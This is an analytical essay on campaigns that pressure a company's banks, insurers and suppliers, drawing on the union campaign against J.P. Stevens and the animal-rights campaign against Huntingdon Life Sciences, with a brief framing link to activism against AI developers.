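# Campaigns against one company's suppliers and financiers, and what they imply for activism against AI developers

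## Why campaigners press a company's suppliers and financiers

A single-company campaign is a sustained effort to change or close one named firm or project. Some of these campaigns direct most of their effort at the banks, insurers, suppliers and customers that the company depends on. Trade unionists in the United States used this method in the 1970s. Animal-rights groups, climate groups and opponents of the arms trade took it up later, and in November 2026 opponents of AI development tried to stop Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic makes the AI model Claude.

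A company can often ignore campaigners who protest at its gate, because it does not need them. But it often does need banks and suppliers that have little reason to defend it, so campaigners press those firms even though they did not do what the campaigners object to.

The Canadian timber company MacMillan Bloedel was in this position. *Building Chains and Directing Flows* (Zietsma and Winn, 2008) traces 24 years of conflict in British Columbia over clearcutting, the practice of felling every tree on a large tract. From the early 1980s environmentalists blockaded the company's logging roads, and it responded with court orders that one executive said would "stop them cold". In the summer of 1993 police arrested more than 700 protesters at Clayoquot Sound, and the company went on clearcutting. But it sold much of its wood abroad, and some of the buyers had brands to protect. Greenpeace showed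 Scott Paper UK a parody of one of Scott's own advertisements, set in a clearcut, and Scott became the first customer to cancel a contract. Others threatened to follow. In June 1998 MacMillan Bloedel announced that it would phase out clearcutting. Managers had also spent 18 months in private talks with environmentalists and First Nations (Canada's aboriginal peoples), which contributed to the decision. But executives recalled that they had felt alone over market access, because no other timber company was yet losing customers.

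The primary target is the company the campaign wants to change or close. A secondary target does business with the primary target, and a tertiary target does business with a secondary one. For example, if neighbours want a restaurant to stop playing loud music after midnight, the restaurant is the primary target, the brewery that supplies its beer is a secondary target, and a supermarket that stocks the brewery's bottles is a tertiary target. If the brewery stopped deliveries, that would be a withdrawal, and another brewery that took over the deliveries would be a replacement provider.

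### When a supplier leaves, and when that stops the company

Two inequalities capture most of the mechanism. A supplier leaves when

*expected yearly cost of staying > yearly profit from the account.*

The cost of staying covers security, staff distress and lost reputation, each weighted by how likely it is. Call this the exit condition. A campaign stops the primary target only when

*lowest price any replacement will accept > highest price the target can bear.*

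The replacement condition is that a company can't replace a withdrawn service at a price it can bear. The most it can bear to pay is what it would cost to do without the service. If it can operate without the service, no number of withdrawals will close it.

Suppose a broker charges a client £120,000 a year, spends £70,000 on the work and keeps £50,000. A campaign then adds £200,000 a year to the broker's costs through guards, resignations and the loss of other clients. The broker now loses £150,000 a year on the account, so it drops the client. The client finds a small private firm that has no household customers, and the campaign can raise this firm's costs by only £80,000 a year. The firm also spends £70,000 on the work and wants £50,000 in profit, so it charges £200,000. The client pays £80,000 a year more than before, so if its annual profit was £3 million, it is now £2.92 million.

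Any added cost above £50,000 was enough to make the broker drop the client. To close the client this way, the campaign would have to add more than £3 million a year, sixty times as much, to the costs of every firm willing to act as its broker. The client could also have kept its first broker by paying the broker's extra costs, and let it go only because another firm was cheaper. A supplier's withdrawal is therefore good evidence that pressure affected the supplier, but only weak evidence that it affected the company.

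### What the outcome depends on

The inequalities imply that five factors matter: the size of the account, the number of replacements, the supplier's visibility, the timing of the contract, and whether the target could survive granting the demand.

The relevant measure of size is how much the supplier earns from the targeted company. Even a very large bank can be easy to sway if that client provides very little of its income, which is how a few dozen campaigners sometimes get a result from a firm thousands of times their size.

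How much a company suffers when suppliers and financiers withdraw depends on what the cheapest replacement charges. Even ten withdrawals in a row do little damage if an eleventh firm will do the work at a price the company can afford. A government can also be the replacement, and it can provide a service without making a profit. This became important in the campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British animal-testing company.

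A visible supplier has more reputation to lose. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*, a chapter that models the choice between two possible targets, shows why activists may target a consumer-facing company that cares about its name instead of the firms in its supply chain that do the harm. Eesley, DeCelles and Lenox, in *Through the mud or in the boardroom*, cite earlier studies in which activists tended to choose larger, more visible, consumer-oriented firms. But if the most exposed suppliers leave first, the remaining ones have the least to fear, and each further withdrawal should be harder to get.

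Timing affects how easily a supplier or financier can leave. A supplier in the middle of a contract may owe damages if it walks away, while at renewal it can simply not sign. A bank that has already paid out a loan has little left to refuse until the borrower needs another. An underwriting bank, which sells a company's new shares to investors for a fee, matters to a campaign only until the sale closes. Other troubles can also make a supplier or financier easier to press at a particular time. Baron and Yurday (2004), in *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign Rainforest Action Network and Citigroup (C)*, report the campaign manager's view that the environmental group began to make progress with Citigroup in the summer of 2002, when criticism over the Enron and Grubman scandals had already weakened the bank.

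Leaving also carries political risks, because the campaigners' opponents can press the same firms. Canadian forest unions threatened to boycott customers who sided with the environmentalists. Bocconi University's *Banks Under Pressure* describes how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo quit a climate alliance of banks amid pressure from Republican lawmakers. In 2021 Texas passed a law barring state investment in, and contracts with, certain financial firms that it deemed to be boycotting energy companies. A federal judge struck the law down in February 2026 (Duckworth, Huber and Pierce, 2026, *Texas Judge Strikes Down Anti-ESG “Boycott” Law*). So a supplier leaves when staying would cost it more than the profit from the account plus the cost of leaving. The decision can change when those costs do. BankTrack, a group that campaigns on bank lending, counted rolled-back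 climate policies at several banks among its setbacks of 2025.

MacMillan Bloedel could meet campaigners' demand to stop clearcutting and still sell wood. Greenpeace even agreed to help market timber from a joint venture between the company and First Nations. A company that campaigners want to close cannot give them what they want and stay in business.

### The theory of activism aimed at firms

Baron and Diermeier (2007), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, put that difference into a formal model. An activist makes a demand, promises a reward *r* if the firm accepts, and threatens a harm *h* if it refuses. The firm concedes if and only if

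*π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h,*

where *π(x_D)* is its profit after giving in and *π(x_0)* its profit from carrying on as before. If the demand is closure, *π(x_D)* is zero. With no reward on offer, the firm concedes only if the harm is at least as large as its entire profit. For the client in the invented example that means £3 million a year, the same figure that came out of the replacement condition. For the broker, whose only concession is to drop one client, it means £50,000.

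The model may also explain why suppliers hear more threats than promises. An activist has to deliver a reward only if the firm accepts its demands, and harm only if the firm refuses. Threatening a firm that will probably accept therefore takes little effort, because the activist will seldom have to carry out the threat. In Baron and Diermeier's worked case, the ratio of reward to harm is *(1 − p)β / pα*, where *p* is the chance that the firm is of the responsive type, and *α* and *β* set how hard rewards and harm, respectively, are to deliver. If they are equally hard to deliver and *p* is 0.8, the best campaign threatens four times as much harm as it offers reward. If *p* is 0.2, the proportions reverse. Baron and Diermeier modelled an activist facing its main target, but a supplier that does little business with that target fits the description of a responsive firm rather well.

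They also identify a hold-up problem, in which a firm that gives in may only invite the next demand, and so has reason to resist unless the activists can commit to stopping. MacMillan Bloedel got about four months' respite after its 1998 announcement before environmentalists widened their campaign to every coastal forest company in the province. A supplier worries less about this because, once it has dropped the client, it has nothing more to concede over that client.

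Such models are part of the research on what economists call private politics, the attempt to change firms directly instead of through the state. According to Baron (2016), in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, American activists of the 1970s concentrated on government. When new regulation slowed, many turned to companies, and where a company was too costly to attack or was barely affected, they moved on to its supply and distribution chains. A former head of the Rainforest Action Network said the group had hoped for "more democracy in the marketplace than in the government". King (2011) gives the less idealistic reason that disruption should have more effect on a corporation because a few senior managers make the decisions. Campaigners now teach the approach to one another. Mind the Gap's *Targeting actors with leverage over the company* recommends it for companies that resist,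 and advises that it works best where harm is clearly linked to the company. In Baron's model, however, some firms are still too hard for activists to threaten.

All this assumes that managers weigh what they stand to lose. The political scientist Joseph Luders built a theory of the US civil rights movement on that assumption, comparing a target's losses from a protest with its losses from giving in. In *Vacillators or Resisters?*, Turner and De Fazio set out his predictions. Luders expects a target to concede if it would lose a lot from the disruption and little by conceding. Suppliers are usually in this position. If a target would lose a lot either way, he expects it to swing between token concessions, negotiation and repression. If it would lose a lot only by conceding, he expects it to resist firmly.

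The Alabama property magnate Sidney Smyer fits Luders's theory. ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons* recounts how he led the business elite's push for integration in Birmingham in 1963, under pressure from a boycott, while saying "I'm still a segregationist". William Craig, Northern Ireland's home affairs minister in 1968, is a counterexample. He faced high costs whether he conceded or resisted, so under the theory he should have wavered. Turner and De Fazio show that he resisted throughout and lost his cabinet post for it, and they conclude that the theory needs room for ideology and emotion. Two cases settle nothing, but they suggest that the theory is safer to apply to a bank, which has little commitment to any one of its thousands of clients, than to the founders of the targeted company, who may be more like Craig.

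### Persuasion and threats in American law

Boycotts and vandalism both make it more expensive for a supplier to keep working with a targeted company, but the law treats them very differently. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co* (1982). In 1966 Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, presented local officials with demands for racial equality. When the officials did not give a satisfactory answer, several hundred people at a meeting of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, voted to boycott the county's white merchants. A state judge later found that the boycott's main purpose was to make the merchants pressure the authorities. The merchants were thus largely secondary targets, though several held public office themselves.

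Watchers stood outside the shops and wrote down the names of Black customers, which organisers read out at meetings and printed in a newspaper. In separate incidents, attackers fired into houses and threw a brick through a windshield. The merchants sued, and the judge held 130 defendants jointly liable for about $1.25 million in damages, covering seven years of lost business.

The Supreme Court reversed, with no justice dissenting. It held that the First Amendment protected the boycott's nonviolent elements, and that speech does not lose that protection "simply because it may embarrass others or coerce them into action". Writing down shoppers' names was lawful. Violence and threats of violence were not protected, but the merchants could recover only the losses they caused. To hold someone liable for belonging to the group, the merchants would have had to show that the group itself had unlawful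 aims and that the member specifically intended to further them.

A leader could be liable for other people's unlawful acts if he had authorised, directed or ratified them, or if his speeches were likely to incite lawless action that then followed within a reasonable time. Speeches could also be evidence that he had given specific instructions for violence. Charles Evers, the NAACP's field secretary, had told a crowd in 1969 that boycott breakers would have their necks broken, but the Court refused to hold him liable. The trial judge had identified no boycott violence after 1966, and the justices found that the speeches neither incited nor specifically authorised violence.

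By this reasoning, campaigners in the United States may tell an insurer that they will picket its offices and publicise its client list, but may not hint at damage to a director's house. Even peaceful pressure has limited protection. The justices stressed that the boycotters were seeking constitutional rights and were not the merchants' competitors, and they left open how far a narrowly drawn statute could restrict "certain types of secondary pressure". The ruling does not bind British courts.

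Firms that withdraw together run a legal risk because antitrust law restricts agreements between businesses. X Corp., Elon Musk's social media company, sued Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other advertisers over an alleged boycott. A Texas federal judge dismissed the case, and in November 2026 the brands were defending the dismissal on appeal, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

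Trade unions have less freedom than the Claiborne boycotters had. The Court accepted that Congress may prohibit unions' secondary boycotts and picketing, to keep neutral employers and their workers out of other people's disputes. A union that wants to put pressure on an employer's banks must therefore use means that labour law allows.

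## The union campaign against J.P. Stevens, 1976 to 1980

J.P. Stevens was the second-largest textile company in the United States, with about seventy plants in the South and more than 40,000 workers. In 1963 the Textile Workers' Union of America picked it as the first big southern mill owner to organise, hoping that others would follow. *Organizing a Labor Law Violator* (Minchin, 2005) uses the union's records to show how Stevens resisted. The company illegally fired 69 union supporters in the first four months, and by the time the last of them got their jobs back, in December 1967, the drive had collapsed. Between 1965 and 1976 the authorities cited Stevens for breaking labour law in fifteen cases. It paid about $1.3 million in back pay, or little more than $100,000 a year, which was a small cost for keeping the union out of its plants.

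In 1974 the union narrowly won a vote at Stevens's seven plants in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, which employed about 3,000 people. Stevens then refused to agree a contract. In 1976 the union merged into the Amalgamated Clothing and Textile Workers Union (ACTWU), which called a national boycott of Stevens products. Churches, civil rights groups and feminist organisations backed the boycott, but Minchin judges that it had only a mild effect on sales. Shoppers often could not tell which products to avoid. According to a biography of the cartoonist Charles Schulz, excerpted on a UNC Libraries blog, part of the problem was that the "Peanuts" characters on Stevens's best-selling sheets hid the maker's identity. The boycott also made recruiting harder for the union, since the company could tell its workers that the union was out to destroy their jobs.

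### What the law let a union do

In 1947 Congress banned secondary boycotts by unions, overriding President Truman's veto (Shaw 2021). *Secondary boycotts (Section 8(b)(4))*, a guide from the federal labour board (NLRB), sets out the rule. A union may not "threaten, coerce, or restrain" a neutral firm to make it stop dealing with the employer in the dispute. It may ask the neutral firm's manager to stop, because asking is only persuasion, but it may not urge the firm's staff to strike, even without threats. A firm that suffers losses from an unlawful secondary boycott can sue for damages.

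In 1964 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed peaceful pickets outside a shop if they asked customers only to avoid the employer's product. In 1980 the Court upheld the ban on picketing that predictably leads customers to boycott the shop itself. The legality of leafleting was uncertain until 1988, when the Court ruled that peaceful leafleting of consumers is not coercion. ACTWU's cautious lawyers therefore allowed no pickets at shops, and for a long time boycott organisers had to stand a block away to hand out leaflets.

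Ray Rogers, the organiser who ran the campaign against Stevens's business partners, described planning it in a 1982 interview that his consultancy, Corporate Campaign, has republished. In the spring of 1976 he drew a circle for Stevens in the middle of a large chart, with arrows pointing at it from every side, each standing for a way to apply pressure. He called the plan a financial campaign until the lawyers objected that the name suggested an attempt to cut off Stevens's credit. He renamed it a "corporate campaign", and unions have used the term ever since.

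Rogers mapped the directors Stevens shared with other companies and the institutions that lent it money. In his 1981 article *How to Confront Corporations*, in Business and Society Review, he put the company's outstanding loans at $230 million, of which insurers had lent $190 million. He thought the insurers were the ones who could force a settlement, but he began with the shared directors, which also suited the lawyers better. A bank could drop Stevens's chairman from its board and keep lending to Stevens, so a union that demanded his removal was not obviously demanding that the bank stop doing business with the company. This argument had limits, because the NLRB's guide warns that a union can break the law even when it seeks less than a complete break.

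### Manufacturers Hanover, Avon and New York Life

The campaign opened in March 1977 at Stevens's annual meeting in New York. About 4,000 people demonstrated outside, and about 600 went in with shareholders' proxies. *How union "wrapped up" textile giant J.P. Stevens* (Madigan 1980) gives the same figures as Rogers, who meant the meeting as a warning to every firm with ties to Stevens.

Rogers's first outside target was Manufacturers Hanover, the country's fourth-largest bank. Its board included James Finley, the chairman of Stevens, and David Mitchell, a Stevens director who ran the cosmetics company Avon. Unions kept large deposits and pension funds at the bank. Rogers wrote to them describing the bank's ties to Stevens and asking what dealings they had with the bank, but the lawyers did not let him ask anyone to withdraw money. They also stopped him from giving reporters the unions' replies,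 so he told the reporters which unions to call. One union local withdrew $6.4 million, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *North Carolina textile workers win union recognition*, and Rogers recalled press reports that $1 billion might follow.

By March 1978 both men were off the bank's board. Rogers's explanation was much like the exit condition. He said he was fighting only "what J.P. Stevens was worth to Manufacturers Hanover", perhaps $50 or $60 million, rather than a bank with about $40 billion. He also thought it essential to press one bank at a time. If campaigners demonstrate at six banks, none loses ground to the others, but a bank targeted alone loses deposits to its competitors and has less reason to take their advice to stand firm.

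Two weeks later Mitchell left the Stevens board too. In the Forbes article *Show 'Em The Clenched Fist!*, Raskin (1978) attributes his departure to a boycott of Avon that union sympathisers had started at the National Women's Conference the previous November. According to an October 1980 newspaper report, which Corporate Campaign also republished, Mitchell denied any connection with the Stevens dispute. But Rogers remembered a press release in which Mitchell said he could not let Avon's name be drawn further into the controversy.

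The union used a different threat against New York Life, a mutual insurer whose policyholders nominally owned it and could vote for its directors. Hardly any of them voted, because there was only ever one list of candidates. Under New York law, a rival candidate could force a contested election with signatures from 0.1 per cent of policyholders, or about 6,300 people. The sitting directors could not then spend company money on their campaign. Raskin quotes a management supporter's estimate that it would cost at least a dollar to reach each of more than six million policyholders. The directors would have had to find that money themselves, so the threat put pressure on the people making the decision as well as on the company.

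New York Life's chairman, Manning Brown, told Forbes that he had no intention of giving in. Three days later, on 11 September 1978, the union announced that it would nominate two outsiders. By the next day Brown had resigned from the Stevens board and Finley from New York Life's. The lawyers then told Rogers to leave the insurer alone, because with no shared director left to complain about, further pressure would have looked like an attack on the insurer's loans to Stevens.

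The same approach failed at the Seamen's Bank for Savings. Its chairman, Virgil Conway, refused to leave the Stevens board despite picketing in Manhattan and a long letter-writing campaign, and he was still on it in October 1980. The picketing was probably the closest the union came to the legal limit. Conway told Raskin that a few depositors had closed their accounts but others had opened new ones in support, so the bank had not suffered at all. Rogers had said that banks were among the most vulnerable of all businesses, but their vulnerability seems to have depended on whether customers cared and which side they took.

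### Metropolitan Life

The last target was Metropolitan Life, which held about $97 million of Stevens's debt. Nobody from Metropolitan sat on the Stevens board, so Rogers looked for a less direct link. He found that Metropolitan's head, Richard Shinn, sat with Finley on the board of a third company, Sperry, and belonged to the committee that had renominated Finley there. The union was now pressing a lender, and this thin connection mainly let it do so without citing the loans.

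By Rogers's account, the union's secretary-treasurer approved the plan on 22 August 1980. On 25 September the union asked the state insurance department for access to Metropolitan's list of policyholders, so that it could run two candidates for the board. Raskin's source had estimated that reaching New York Life's policyholders would cost a dollar each. At that rate, Metropolitan's sitting directors would have needed $23 million to reach all 23 million of their company's policyholders. The day after the union's request, Shinn asked for a meeting, and on 30 September he met the union's president. Workers ratified a contract with Stevens on 19 October.

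Shinn said he had put no pressure on Stevens, but *The Stevens Settlement* (Raskin, 1980) names him as one of three go-betweens in the talks. Another was Conway, who had never given in to the union.

### What the two sides agreed

The contract covered 3,500 workers at ten plants in four locations, according to Ruben (1981), *Industrial relations in 1980 influenced by inflation and recession*. Stevens agreed to deduct union dues from pay, to follow seniority rules and to accept binding arbitration of disputes. The 3,000 workers in Roanoke Rapids got two raises of 8.5 per cent, one backdated to July 1979. These raises only brought their pay level with that at Stevens's non-union plants. The company also agreed to honour contracts at any other plant where the union won an election in the next two and a half years.

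In return, the union ended its boycott and promised that it would "not engage in any 'corporate campaign' against the Company". The clause barred it from trying to get Stevens directors to resign, remove Stevens executives from other boards or restrict the company's credit. This dealt with the hold-up problem that Baron and Diermeier later described, because Stevens could give in without fearing that the union would use the same tactics to win the next contract.

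Like MacMillan Bloedel, Stevens could grant the demand and stay in business. Granting it was even fairly cheap, since the raises matched what the company already paid elsewhere and more than nine-tenths of its workers remained outside the contract. Because Stevens could meet the demand, Metropolitan Life could do more than keep it as a borrower or drop it, the two choices in the simple exit condition. Shinn could also help the two sides settle, which would end his own problem. A lender doesn't have this option when campaigners want the borrower closed.

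### Why Stevens signed

The talks between Stevens and the union began before the union targeted Metropolitan Life, so pressure from the insurer can't have started them, though Rogers said it forced Stevens to the bargaining table. Whitney Stevens became chief executive at the start of 1980, and Minchin writes that he was keen to reach a truce and that the two sides talked secretly for several months before they agreed. Minchin also cites a trade-paper article headlined "Stevens–ACTWU Shape Up Comprehensive Agreement", which he dates to 31 July 1980, three weeks before Rogers got permission to target Metropolitan and eight weeks before the union contacted the insurance department. The union's threat to Metropolitan may well have hurried the final stage of the talks.

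The earlier pressure may still have helped. Raskin thought the financial campaign had built momentum towards a settlement in a way that the boycott and strikes could not. Company spokesmen insisted that its only effect had been to stir up ill feeling and delay a deal. Yet Stevens wanted the tactic banned in writing and specifically mentioned credit, which suggests that it saw the campaign as more than an insult. However, Rogers and the newspapers reported a series of resignations, but no lender that called in a loan or refused a new one, so the campaign never tested whether Stevens could have replaced its lenders.

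Ruben lists other causes: the change of leadership, increasingly severe rulings from the labour board and the courts, the time and money both sides had spent, and weariness. The rulings can't explain much on their own, because Stevens had put up with adverse rulings since the 1960s. The boycott had not cut sales by much. The union's president credited the workers who had held out in Roanoke Rapids, the boycott, the lawsuits and Rogers. The new chief executive is the best explanation of the timing. His reasons for wanting a truce are less clear, but they probably include the corporate campaign, years of litigation and bad publicity. The campaign deserves more credit if it also helped to bring about the change of leadership, but none of these accounts offers evidence that it did.

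The union had spent $10 million on the fight in four years, but the gains did not spread. Stevens kept paying the same wages at its union and non-union plants, so organisers had little to offer the workers they were trying to recruit. Meanwhile, imports were closing mills across the South, and Stevens's American workforce fell from 44,100 in 1977 to 23,400 in 1987. In 1988, when the company was taken over and broken up, only 10 per cent of its workforce was unionised, according to Facing South's *A New Day in Dixie* (1994).

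The method spread, and by 1997 unions had run corporate campaigns against perhaps 100 companies, according to FindLaw's *Private Litigation Addressing Corporate Campaign Activity*. At Stevens, however, the union had agreed to give up the method. In October 1983 it accepted $1 million to settle its outstanding charges against the company, ending the twenty-year drive.

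## The campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences: tactics and early results

Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals on animals for the companies that made them. Regulators required most of this work, so a customer could move it to another laboratory but could seldom do without it. At the end of 2000 the company had 1,315 employees, most of them in eastern England and about 200 in the United States. Huntingdon could not end the campaign against it by signing a contract, as J.P. Stevens had, because the campaigners wanted the company to close.

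### The film, the debt and the founders

In 1997 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed an undercover reporter's footage of Huntingdon staff punching and shaking beagles. A court later convicted two of the men of cruelty. The American group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals also investigated the company, but stopped protesting after Huntingdon threatened it with legal action.

Life Sciences Research's *Form 10-K* (2002), the annual report of Huntingdon's later American parent, blames the allegations and the British government's response for cancelled orders and a fall in new ones. Revenue dropped from $104.3 million in 1997 to $87.2 million in 1998. Investors put in £22.1 million in September 1998, and the banks agreed to leave £24.5 million of loans in place until 31 August 2000. Huntingdon borrowed the full amount. It made a loss in every year from 1997 to 2001. The campaign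 began in November 1999, nine months before Huntingdon had to ask its banks for more time.

The campaign's founders had practised on much smaller businesses. *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) lists five British establishments that closed between 1990 and 1999 after activists concentrated on them, including Consort Kennels, which bred beagles for laboratories, and Hillgrove Farm, which bred cats. A former prisoner from the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), a name under which activists commit crimes against businesses that use animals, recalled that he and others had previously gone "all over the place". After Hillgrove closed, Greg Avery, Natasha Avery and Heather Nicholson founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC). Huntingdon was by far the largest target the movement had chosen. Unlike a family farm, it had public shareholders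 and owed money to banks.

### An open group, local protesters and secret cells

The above-ground part of the campaign centred on the founders' organisation, SHAC UK, which did most of the research into who did business with Huntingdon, chose the targets and published their details. Local groups, many of them older than SHAC, then decided for themselves what to do. Small underground cells, which acted in secret and broke the law, often under the ALF name, also chose their own actions. Nobody had to give orders, because everyone could work from the same published information. Ellefsen and Busher find the exact relationship between the open and secret parts hard to determine, but later trials showed that some people in SHAC UK had taken part in both.

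Most of the campaign's actions were lawful. Between 2000 and 2002, activists held about 850 lawful demonstrations outside Huntingdon's two main British sites, each with between four and 1,000 people. For 2006, police recorded about 1,200 incidents connected with animal research in Britain, most of them related to SHAC, and classed a quarter as crimes. But these counts don't reflect severity, since a four-person picket and a firebombing each count once. The figure of 850 also leaves out protests at the company's banks and suppliers.

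Early on, activists camped outside the homes of directors, customers and shareholders. Others damaged cars and houses, made threats and set fires. In 2001 the British drug industry's trade association reported 60 cases of property damage, 135 protests at private homes and seven attacks that caused slight injuries. That year SHAC UK put more effort into secondary and tertiary targets, including the customers and service providers of Huntingdon's business partners.

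In February 2001 three masked men beat Brian Cass, Huntingdon's managing director, outside his home. The weapon was a pickaxe handle according to Ellefsen and Busher, but a baseball bat according to other accounts. Someone also assaulted the marketing director, Andrew Gay, on his doorstep. SHAC UK's spokeswoman condemned the attacks, but some prominent activists did not.

### What happened to the people targeted

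The campaign targeted many people whose only connection to Huntingdon was financial. In March 2000 SHAC wrote to the company's 1,700 private British shareholders and threatened to picket them, according to IR Impact's *That sinking feeling*, and hundreds sold immediately. A 70-year-old pensioner who kept his shares found protesters outside his house with pictures of beagle puppies. In July 2001 activists holed and set adrift a sailboat belonging to an executive of the Bank of New York, which administered the certificates through which Americans held Huntingdon's shares.

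Activists sent hundreds of letters to the neighbours of people with links to Huntingdon, and some of the letters falsely accused those people of being paedophiles. Activists also threatened to hurt people's children.

Two of the campaign's targets described their experiences in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Eco-Terrorism Specifically Examining Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty ("SHAC")* (2008), the record of a hearing in October 2005. Mark Bibi, the company's lawyer, had received night-time calls and faced protesters with bullhorns. He later woke to a smashed windscreen and slogans across his house, which he called "a terrifying, life-changing event". Skip Boruchin, a share dealer in Oklahoma, said that vandals had struck his office four times and that SHAC had published details of his 90-year-old mother and urged people to harass her. He kept dealing in the shares,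 but said he was "gravely frightened" for his family.

In these accounts, the exit condition also involves a mismatch, since a bank's profit from Huntingdon went to the bank while the threats reached its managers at home. John Lewis of the FBI told senators that managers asked themselves whether to put their staff and families through this, or to step back "at some small expense to me". The textile union had lawfully used the same kind of mismatch against New York Life's directors.

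### The loan that nearly closed the company

Shareholders left first. The fund manager Phillips & Drew sold its large stake after bomb threats. HSBC and Barclays received threatening letters and stopped holding Huntingdon shares on behalf of investors. The London share price fell from almost 28p in early 2000 to little more than 2p by the end of the year. On 27 December the New York Stock Exchange suspended Huntingdon's shares because the company was worth less than the exchange's minimum of $50 million.

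The loan was more dangerous. By the time it fell due in August 2000, the Royal Bank of Scotland had taken over the original lender, NatWest. The Royal Bank extended the loan for short periods, and Huntingdon's chairman, Andrew Baker, agreed to lend the company up to £2 million himself. In mid-January 2001 newspapers reported that the bank had cancelled the loan. The company denied this in The Pharma Letter's *Huntingdon fighting to survive* (2001), saying that the £22.6 million remained available until 19 January, and its later accounts give the same date. So the bank let an extension run out rather than calling the loan in early.

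BBC News' *Drug testing lab saved* (2001) reported that Huntingdon reached a deal late on Friday 19 January, with the loan about to expire, that replaced the Royal Bank with an American lender. The lender was Stephens, an investment firm from Arkansas. Two other banks from the original group remained as lenders. The new loan ran until June 2006, at 1.75 percentage points above the interbank lending rate. Stephens also got the right to buy shares cheaply later. By March it held 15.5 per cent of Huntingdon's shares, so it stood to lose its own investment if the company failed.

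According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, the Royal Bank agreed to write off £11 million of Huntingdon's debt after the government intervened. But Huntingdon's accounts showed the full £22.6 million as refinanced. Most likely, the bank took a loss when it handed over its share of the loan, and Huntingdon owed as much as before.

The financial regulator let the new lender stay anonymous, but its name soon came out. Avery said all Huntingdon had done was "to survive bankruptcy", and SHAC promised to pursue anyone still connected with the company, according to The Pharma Letter's *Huntingdon rescued by US backer*. In *Huntingdons 11th hour reprieve* (2001), the campaign group Animal Aid said the deal looked like "no more than a stay of execution". Investors were more hopeful, and BBC News' *Lab firm faces fresh struggle* (2001) reported that the share price doubled on the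 Monday.

That spring Huntingdon lost its London market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell a company's shares. Winterflood Securities held out longer than most but left after threats of violence to its directors and traders at home. Dresdner Kleinwort Wasserstein and Charles Schwab Europe soon followed. The shares still traded in London, at between 2p and 5.5p, until the listing ended in January 2002.

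### The government as banker

By July 2001 no commercial bank in Britain would give Huntingdon an account. Ellefsen and Busher write that the company was reportedly hours from bankruptcy that month when the Bank of England rescued it, and The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company* described it in similar terms. Ministers described more limited help to Parliament. The trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, said in Hansard (2001), the official record of debates, that her department would operate banking facilities for Huntingdon but would give it no overdraft "or other financial support", and that Huntingdon would pay the direct costs. A Treasury minister said, also in Hansard (2001), that the facilities ran through the department's own accounts at the Bank of England and that Huntingdon was not the Bank's customer.

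The government therefore lent nothing in July. It gave Huntingdon a way to handle more than £100 million a year in receipts and payments, which a company with over a thousand staff could hardly do without. The new money that month was a £2 million loan from Stephens. Hewitt also said in an answer in Hansard (2001) that the department had agreed, at the time of the January refinancing, to provide basic banking if necessary. The claim that Huntingdon came within hours of bankruptcy fits January much better than July, because in January it needed a lender for £22.6 million on the day the old loan expired.

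### Replacing the replacements

Huntingdon then moved its legal home to the United States, where shareholders had more privacy. A new company in Maryland, Life Sciences Research, offered its own shares in exchange for Huntingdon's. SHAC pressured the financial firms involved but failed to stop the exchange, which the company completed in March 2002.

On 9 January 2002, Stephens announced that it would cut all its ties with Huntingdon, which BBC News' *US bank turns back on Huntingdon* (2002) called a fresh blow. But Stephens had already found buyers for its loans and shares. In February it passed them to investors whose names the company kept secret, and the main loan still ran until 2006. Any list of firms that left would count Stephens's withdrawal as a success for SHAC, though it took no money out of Huntingdon.

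The pattern continued with other services. Marsh, Huntingdon's insurance broker, pulled out after protesters demonstrated outside its offices. In December 2002 the government announced that it would provide insurance instead. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Huntingdon bail-out* described this as the first state cover for a commercial company outside the special case of terrorism. Huntingdon repaid the full cost of arranging it, Hewitt said in Hansard (2003), but the department accepted that it might have to meet claims, which left taxpayers with a risk that Huntingdon's fees did not obviously cover. Deloitte, the parent company's auditor, left after protests at its British and American offices, and Hugh Scott replaced it, according to Accountancy Age's *Huntingdon parent escapes penalties*. By March 2006, before the old loan fell due, the company had a new one of $70 million, according to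 Life Sciences Research's *Form 8-K* (2007).

The share listing proved harder to replace. Bibi told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that by 2005 more than 40 market makers had stopped dealing in the parent company's shares, and that only Boruchin's firm still dealt in them consistently. Carr Securities of New York tried dealing in them that September. Vandals attacked a yacht club that some of its executives were thought to use, and Carr stopped three days later.

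The New York Stock Exchange was due to list the company that same month. The exchange had told the company's managers on 22 August that the listing was approved, and on 7 September they arrived to watch the first trade. Minutes before it, the exchange's president told them she was postponing the listing. Bibi said officials then asked only about the animal-rights campaign. The exchange's lawyer, Richard Bernard, apologised for having announced the listing before the exchange had all it needed to decide, but didn't say what was missing. If Bibi remembered the meeting correctly, fear of SHAC is the obvious explanation for the postponement.

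The shares were later listed on the exchange's electronic market. In 2009 Baker, by then chief executive, bought the company and took it private. PharmaTimes' *CEO Baker puts in offer for Life Sciences Research* cites a report that he wanted to move the headquarters back to Britain, where violent activism had declined. Baker had lent Huntingdon money in 2000, when the banks were backing away, and campaigners could do little to frighten off a man they had been targeting for a decade. Once he owned the company, they also had no public shareholders to pressure.

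### More than 250 withdrawals

Lewis told senators in 2005 that SHAC had forced well over 100 companies to cut ties with Huntingdon, including Citibank, Merck and Johnson & Johnson. Ellefsen and Busher put the total at over 250 by the campaign's end in 2014. Probably few campaigns have met the exit condition so often. The replacement condition came close to holding only once, on that Friday in January 2001.

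Based on the parent company's accounts, surviving the campaign cost roughly $2.8 million in 2001, or just under 3 per cent of revenue. The business spent $1.7 million on the move to the United States, $0.5 million on extra security there and $0.4 million on legal and other costs of the campaign, and it wrote off $0.2 million in costs from the old loan. The estimate leaves out lost orders and managers' time. Interest costs fell from $7.2 million to $6.5 million, partly because Huntingdon no longer had to pay for repeated loan extensions.

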